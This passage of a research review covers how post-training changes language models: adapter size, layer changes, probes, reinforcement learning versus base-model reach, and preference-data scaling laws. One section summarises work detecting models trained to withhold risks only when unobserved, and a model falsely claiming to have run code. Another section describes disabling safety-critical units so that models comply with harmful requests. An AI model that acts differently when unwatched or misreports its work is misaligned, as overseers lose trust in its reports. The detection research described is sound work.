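Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert point out that scores keep rising with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that each target score has its own complexity, and that some tasks may need arbitrarily large amounts of information for very high scores. A few thousand bits for 72% and a million for 78% are then points on the same curve. This answers the objection well, but a hypothesis that allows for both early and late gains predicts less than the original seemed to.

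The hypothesis also depends on how complex tasks are without a model. Nobody has measured this, and finding the shortest program without a model is even harder than finding it with one. The best evidence is indirect. When the team applied the same methods to a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, they never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K.

A more important limitation for anyone deciding how much data to collect is that the length includes only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The team trained its maths adapters on the full set of 395,000 examples and then counted only the adapters' parameters. A task can therefore have a very short program that takes many examples to find, and the restated hypothesis, like the original, doesn't imply that a small dataset is enough.

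### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how far program length and the amount of training can come apart. They started from LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix $W$. Their version, TinyLoRA, builds the update mostly from fixed parts:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

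$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the existing matrix and pick out the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many of the model's matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers at 16 bits each, the whole change to the model takes 26 bytes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or by supervised fine-tuning.

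| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much irrelevant information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, about whether the answer is correct. A demonstration carries far more, but much of it concerns wording. The training loss doesn't separate the wording from the reasoning, and a tiny update can't hold both. Excess description length makes the same distinction by subtracting the unpredictable remainder.

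Finding those 26 bytes still took about 90,000 graded answers. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems and sampled four answers to each problem on every pass.

The starting score of 76% may also be too low. In another evaluation that the paper quotes, the same model gets 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to a particular prompt or answer format. But the evidence isn't limited to GSM8K. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the average across six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every size, and the team notes that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the result shows how few parameters need training to bring out skills Qwen learned in pretraining, and other models may need more.

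### From abilities to conduct

GSM8K, translation and IFEval all measure whether a model can do something. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure honesty or harmlessness, and they call their models "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion. This kind of measurement could give different results for a model's conduct, because fine-tuning may change what the model tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

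Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a measurement in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They want to detect behaviour that a model shows only in situations an auditor might not think of. They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. Then they divide the resulting behaviour score by the score after training all the trainable parameters. They hypothesise that a model with a hidden tendency will need fewer updated parameters to show it openly.

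One test used five models trained to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behaviour no more often in these models than in well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters did separate the two groups, because each of the five models learned faster than its control to show the behaviour broadly.

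The method also worked on tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Another of their comparisons is harder to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly with a smaller share of parameters than it needed to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can presumably already write Greek, but turning that ability into a habit took a larger change than amplifying an existing tendency. So even if pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, some changes in behavior may require larger changes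 to the model than others.

The share of trained parameters only roughly approximates the number of bits. The method also needs tuning, because the models learned nothing with too few trained parameters and the differences disappeared with too many. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Retraining only the output layer

These measurements don't show where in a model the change takes place. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. A final matrix, called the output layer, then turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. If alignment changed only style, adjusting the output layer might be enough.

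Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They trained only the base model's output layer to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. They call what the layer learned "superficial knowledge", because training this layer can change the choice of words but not how the model relates one part of a text to another.

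| Test | Base model | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Maths, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmfulness score, 7B (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness score, 13B (lower is better) | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety, most of that in truthfulness and a little over half of that in maths. By contrast, fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's thousand examples raised its harmfulness score to 4.63. The perfect safety scores are less impressive than they look, because the harmfulness test contains only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score.

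On one of the maths problems, the new output layer corrected the base model's method but not its arithmetic. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at \$80 and six dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and got \$203. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and found the correct subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat model got the right total, \$694.

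Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is partly superficial but that reasoning depends on deeper changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition of "superficial", because they see no reason to limit it to what a linear layer can express. They also added the output-layer method to their comparison, where it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K.

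They are right that a change near the output can be large. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million parameters, ten million times as many as the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained, and those 13 altered matrices throughout their model. But the bakery problem is still evidence about the kind of change that alignment makes, because a different choice of words couldn't account for whatever Llama 2 Chat gained in arithmetic.

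### Which layers matter

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer, using Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 32B, a similarity measure on which 1 means the same arrangement of hidden states stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. The weights also changed most near the output. In the 13B model, they changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early layers.

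Zhao and colleagues found that training the top layers worked poorly, although the evidence above seems to support the idea that fine-tuning mainly adjusts the output. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and put the same number of adapter parameters into different blocks. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with adapters in a single inner block and 28% with adapters in every layer. OLMo 2 1B scored 13.5% with adapters in the top block and 19% with adapters in every layer.

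The advantage of the inner layers is probably smaller than the 7B result suggests. The gain was only about three points for the 13B and 32B models. The best choice of blocks also differed from model to model, so the comparison is between the best of several options and a single baseline. Swapping layers between base and fine-tuned models adds little evidence, because the effects were tiny, such as a gain of 0.003 on MMLU. Still, the layers that change most don't seem to be the ones where training helps most, which agrees with what Harada and colleagues found.

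### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this gap to separate two things post-training might change: how a model represents a text and how it uses that representation to answer a question.

The study, published in November 2026, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Laubrock tested what each model represented by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal states. He tested what it answered by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. Both measures use the same sensitivity scale, where 0 is chance and a negative number means the model tends to rank cases the wrong way round.

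One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest possible sensitivity was 4.54.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |

In all three base models, a probe could tell true statements from false ones perfectly. Two of the models largely failed to use this information until they were fine-tuned. The third already used it, and fine-tuning made that model slightly worse.

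The other main task was to say whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Here too the probes did well while the answers were often close to chance or worse. But this time post-training made the answers less accurate on average, in 14 of 18 comparisons. The difference between the two tasks may come from the fine-tuning data. A search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

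To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other at selected words of the prompt. For the authorship task, he did this halfway through the layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Copying the states for the text did not affect the answer, but copying those for the question that followed transferred the whole difference between the base and fine-tuned versions. At that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model uses the text when it processes the question, but either version could still use the other's representation of the text.

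The separation was less clean in the lower layers. In Apertus, the states for the text carried part of the difference in authorship judgments up to layer 12 of 32. In OLMo 2, the states for the negated statement carried up to 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded negation. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other and found the responsible weights in the early layers for authorship and the middle layers for negation. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning alters only the final steps. The locations are approximate, because the combined models sometimes scored higher or lower than both originals.

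Laubrock then tested whether the training data determines how a model uses what it represents. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct in one version and random in another.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other articles from the same collection | 4.28 | 0.13 |
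| Local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the correct labels contained less than 250 bytes of information. Training on them took the model from guessing to judging news articles very accurately. Probes showed almost no change in how the model represented the texts, which suggests that it mostly learned which existing information to use.

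The same labels made the model worse than chance at judging whether chat messages were AI-written. Features that mark a news article as AI-written tend to mark a chat message as human, and the model applied what it had learned from news to chat. A probe trained on news in the base model made the same mistake, and its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. Small datasets can have large effects because they redirect information a model already has, but that redirection can be wrong in cases the examples don't cover.

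This is one experiment on one 7B model. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that Laubrock saw in the official fine-tuned version, so the cause of that decline remains unknown. He regards the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which seems fair. The models' representations of texts mostly survived post-training, but the changes extended to layers well below the output and greatly affected whether the answers were right.

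### Whether safety rests on a few components

Refusing a harmful request may need an even smaller internal change. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, observe that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so. They propose that safety training teaches the model to choose between complying and refusing, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse.

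If the choice is that simple, a small part of the network might be enough to make it. In two Llama chat models, Li and Kim identified a little over 1% of the computing units as critical for safety. Disabling them made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests but only slightly reduced their general abilities. Keeping such units fixed during later fine-tuning helped preserve the models' refusals. Such a concentrated mechanism would help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

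Li and Kim say that their evidence about how models choose between complying and refusing is necessary but not sufficient for their hypothesis, and that safety training may involve subtler changes. Their account also fits blatant requests better than borderline ones. A small group of units could carry out a refusal even if learning when to refuse took many examples, as LIMA's answer about the neighbour's dog suggests.

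## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked

Demonstrations can give a model a method it would never have produced on its own, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only marks the model's own solutions right or wrong. If such training lets a model solve problems it could never solve before, the model must have found the method during training. In games such as Go, programs trained with reinforcement learning discovered strategies that no human taught them, and many researchers expected the same of language models.

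Maths and code became the main test because a program can check the answers. Researchers can generate hundreds of solutions to a problem and count the correct ones, which would be impractical with open-ended advice.

### What pass@k can separate

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share $p$ of its samples. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

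With $p = 0.01$, pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises $p$ to 0.6, pass@1 rises from 1% to 60%, while pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. That pattern suggests training made the model more likely to produce a solution it could already find. If the base model had never found a solution, both measures would start at zero and rise.

Training can also make a model lose solutions it could previously find. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. If training raises the first to 90% and drops the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

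The measure can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In maths, a correct final answer can also be a lucky guess.

### A thousand solutions or a single problem

Two teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to test whether a very small set of worked solutions could make a model good at competition maths. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each. They then chose 1,000 that were well formatted, hard and spread over 50 subject areas. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed. They paired these with carefully organised solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek R1.

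| Study | Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1 | 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1 | All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| LIMO | None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 817 chosen examples | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| LIMO | 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts | 50.2 | 80.6 |

The studies' AIME 2024 scores for the same untrained model differ by ten points, so scores are only comparable within a study. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the effect of using all 59,000 examples instead of the chosen thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so more data could still have a large benefit. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether a thousand examples could match that.

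The result depended heavily on the base model. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on weaker maths and code data, on the same 817 examples. The model scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500. They conclude that a few examples suffice when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly think their data activated a reasoning ability the model already had, but their main experiments used only one base model.

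Neither study shows that the untrained model could have written such solutions itself, because stronger models wrote many of the demonstrations. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the untrained model 64 times per problem and took a majority vote, which scored below the fine-tuned model. But a vote succeeds only when the right answer is the most common one, so this result is weak evidence of what the model can solve occasionally.

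Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no demonstrations in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on one maths problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch, and sampled eight answers per copy. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
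| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

One of the problems that worked well in training asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The smaller Qwen model could already usually do every step of the solution except the last, a cube root. It learned to answer this problem consistently within 100 training steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand training steps after that. One problem can't contain the methods needed for six benchmarks, so the model must have had most of them already.

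Training on the single problem still used about 1.9 million graded answers, at 1,024 per step, before the model reached its best MATH500 score.

Part of the gain also came from fixing the answer format. Before training, the model sometimes produced meaningless text with no final answer. Training it only to vary its output, with no reward for correctness, raised its MATH500 score from 36.0 to 63.4, and training on the best single problem raised it to 73.6. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format correction also explains much of the gain from the full dataset. On Llama, training on one problem did almost as well as training on 1,209, mainly because neither helped much. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

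### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

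On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell, as in the two-problem example above.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to the AIME problems it found hardest, and five of the six problems they could judge had at least one solution that was sound throughout. They found the same result in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is weaker because they checked only two problems.

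They also tested a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its much stronger R1 model, and it beat its base model at every value of $k$. Demonstrations from a stronger model can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, so the 1,000 solutions in s1 and the 817 in LIMO may have taught new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones.

In October 2026, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, extended the comparison to 20 models whose starting points already reasoned at length. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

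- **Finishing** is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is the score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

The subtraction matters because, with eight samples, either model will by chance miss some problems it can solve. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and maths test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Further sampling and reading confirmed a real difference on only five. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

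In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in a solution the gain from reinforcement learning comes from. Training had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

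Four per cent of each of these long solutions is still about 250 tokens, and the base model's own top choices at the same positions recovered far less. So the base model could write most of each solution, but it didn't reliably make the decisions that guide it. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at $k = 256$, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that training had suppressed some useful variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise tests a method designed to protect problems that the base model only occasionally solves, and finds that its gains came mostly from not losing those problems.

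### Solutions the base model did not reach

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), is the main counterexample. According to the summary in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks that the base model failed even with many samples. If so, the findings of Yue and colleagues may hold only for the training lengths and methods they examined. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result.

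Yang's study included ProRL v2, a later model in this line. At the 8,000-token limit used to train ProRL v2, all of its gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. But Yang's definition of reach excludes problems on which the starting model never succeeded and sometimes ran out of tokens. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. Yang tested only physics and maths, with eight samples per problem, so the study doesn't rule out larger gains on other kinds of task.

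*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable during training, but the model increasingly failed other problems it had been able to solve. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay roughly constant even when there are real gains. Some of the change is probably due to chance, since problems chosen because the base model failed every attempt will include some it can occasionally solve.

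The clearest evidence for new methods comes from an artificial task in which researchers can classify every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

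During training, the model began to combine rules, such as by turning "bae" into "a" without the intermediate "bc". Without this training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. The researchers first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with reinforcement learning on circuits too long to simplify that way within the limit. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. Every success used at least one valid combined step. The model also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required on seven of nine circuits.

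This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure the starting model practically never used. It is weaker evidence that the model can now simplify circuits it couldn't have simplified before, because the token limit ruled out the slow method. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, and with a higher limit it might have solved many of the longer ones too. By Yang's classification, some of this gain would count as finishing.

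Pretraining also mattered here. The string-rewriting model learned to combine rules only if its pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions. When the data had as many reductions overall but fewer in a row, the combined steps never became established.

As with Olmo 3, a problem contributes nothing to reinforcement learning when every sampled answer is wrong. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a few demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times per problem to find 20 problems near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The new solutions may owe more to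 the teacher than to the rewards, but about 60 well-chosen demonstrations seem to have helped the models solve problems that they did not solve with rewards alone.

More informative rewards can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success earned a reward, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning merely selects existing behaviours. But a behaviour with a 0.5% chance per sample has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples, so by the pass@256 test, the model could already do it.

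### Creation as a wider reach

That last case depends on how many attempts count. Li and Liu try to make the question precise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's **accessible support** as the behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and divergence from the base model. The budgets are needed because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so a probability above zero isn't enough to count as an ability. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set.

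The definition applies to any training method, so demonstrations can create abilities and reinforcement learning can merely elicit them. To show why reinforcement learning often does the latter, Li and Liu use the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective from the start of this report:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds of a right answer are then multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model was right 1% of the time, the new model is right 99.6% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the new model is right only about 0.002% of the time.

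Many recent training runs drop the penalty, which removes this limit, but they can still reinforce only what they sample. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final answers are rewarded, improving significantly on the base model can take exponentially many graded answers in the worst case.

Li and Liu distinguish rare behaviours, which appear with enough sampling, from behaviours behind a barrier, which require a series of unlikely steps. They count getting past a barrier as creating an ability, and this usually takes something besides a reward for the final answer, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. Plausible examples are the combined rewriting steps and the problems that Cai and colleagues made solvable with a teacher's help.

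The definition clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, because the answer depends on how many attempts and tokens the model is allowed. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training raises this to one in two. With 16 attempts, the base model has a 1.6% chance of success, so the training seems to have created an ability. With 10,000 attempts, the base model is almost certain to succeed, so the same training only elicited an ability it already had. The token limit matters in the same way, as the circuits show. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support is relative to the model, the decoding method, the evaluation and the compute budget, and that it has no unique estimator.

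The definition leaves the budget open, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone planning a training run needs to know whether correct solutions will appear among the handful sampled for each problem, while someone studying what a model learned in pretraining might allow millions of attempts. Researchers could avoid choosing by reporting how success changes with the number of attempts and the token limit, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot score against program length. They would then agree on what the training did, even if they disagreed about which budget to use as the cutoff.

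Some problems are too hard for a base model to solve in any realistic number of attempts. If a solution needs 20 decisions in a row and the model makes each correctly 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Yet the model may be able to carry out every step when asked for it separately. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two things before training, namely whether the base model ever samples a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts and whether it can perform the component skills separately. If complete solutions appear, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If only the skills are present, the model has to learn to combine them, and if the skills are missing too, it has to acquire them first. Qu has tested the framework only on synthetic tasks with three small models, but it suggests a way to estimate with little compute whether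 a handful of examples could be enough.

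## How the gains from preference data shrink as the dataset grows

Developers rely on preference pairs when no program can check an answer. By 2024, two studies had suggested that a developer who already had ten thousand pairs would often gain very little from ten thousand more.

### Early signs of weak returns

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, more data helped modestly. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, produced the largest average gains, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling. The larger models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

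On RewardBench, which tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety, larger training sets often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave better results than training on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. However, HH-RLHF was the best of the four datasets for reasoning at every size. The comparison is mainly evidence that relevant pairs help more than a larger number of less relevant ones.

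*Does RLHF Scale?*, by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), tested the assistant as well as the reward model. They trained reward models on human preferences and on right-or-wrong labels for maths and code, then used them to train models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. Over more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. Sampling more answers to each prompt also soon brought little further gain. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four answers per prompt raised the 9B model's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5, and sixteen raised it only to 53.6. Larger models also benefited less, with the gain on reasoning tests falling from 4.4% for the 9B model to 1.9% for the 200B model.

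Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, and they suspect errors in the reward model are the cause. The reward model kept improving with more data, however. In an experiment on 11,000 maths questions, adding new questions helped more than adding the same number of solutions to old ones. Neither study gave a formula for how much a larger preference dataset should help.

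### The best of many random draws

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, the gain in reward over the starting model grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

The formula is based on the idea that training on preferences resembles picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of a model's possible answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because very good answers are rare. For a large number of draws $n$, the best one is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above average.

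Preference data shows which answers are good, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. The divergence budget matters because a model has to change a lot to give only exceptional answers. Always giving the best of $n$ draws takes a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. A model with a budget of 3.6 therefore can't fully use data that would identify the best of 10,000.

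For the theorem, Aouad and colleagues assume that every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$, the overlap parameter. Whoever picks the pairs does so without knowing the rewards. Under these assumptions, no training method can achieve a gain $\Delta$ greater than

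$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof limits the gain in two ways. The divergence budget implies that, for any positive $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The size of the dataset implies the same limit with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, because answers that nobody compared have only an average expected reward, and on average at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant. Minimizing each limit over $t$ gives the two halves of the bound.

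Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly achievable by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair, instead of comparing $2M$ answers once each. With 10,000 comparisons, this ranks 141 answers completely. When $M$ and $K$ are large, picking the top relevant answer from such a ranking achieves at least about 71% of the upper bound. The same growth rate holds with noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which labels are more often right than wrong.

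### What ten times the data buys

If every answer is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$) and the divergence budget is large enough not to matter, the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$, ignoring small constants.

| Comparisons | $\log M$ | Bound, in standard deviations | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.72 | |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 4.29 | 15.5% |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 4.80 | 11.8% |
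| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 5.26 | 9.5% |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{11.51/9.21}$, an increase of about 12%, or 11% with the constants included. To get this increase, the developer also has to raise the divergence budget from about 9.2 to 11.5. If the budget stayed at 9, the extra 90,000 comparisons wouldn't raise the bound.

The 12% figure depends on the overlap parameter $p$. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, 10,000 comparisons cover at most about 20 relevant answers and 100,000 cover about 200, and the exact bound rises by 32% between the two sizes. Nobody has measured $p$ for a real dataset, so the law is more useful for showing the general shape of the curve than for predicting a particular developer's gain.

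### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a chatbot comparison site and paired the answers to each prompt, which gave 300,000 pairs. The large model's scores, which they call the gold rewards, determined the preferred answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs.

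For each of 128 new prompts, each small model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192, and the team looked up that answer's gold reward. Too few answers may not include an excellent one, and with too many, the small model may pick one that it mistakenly scores too high. The team therefore recorded the gain at whichever number of answers worked best.

For the 0.6B model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve also explained at least 97% of the variation for the larger models when the labels were clean. When added noise changed about a third of the labels, the curve still explained 95 to 96%, though $\log M$ then fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

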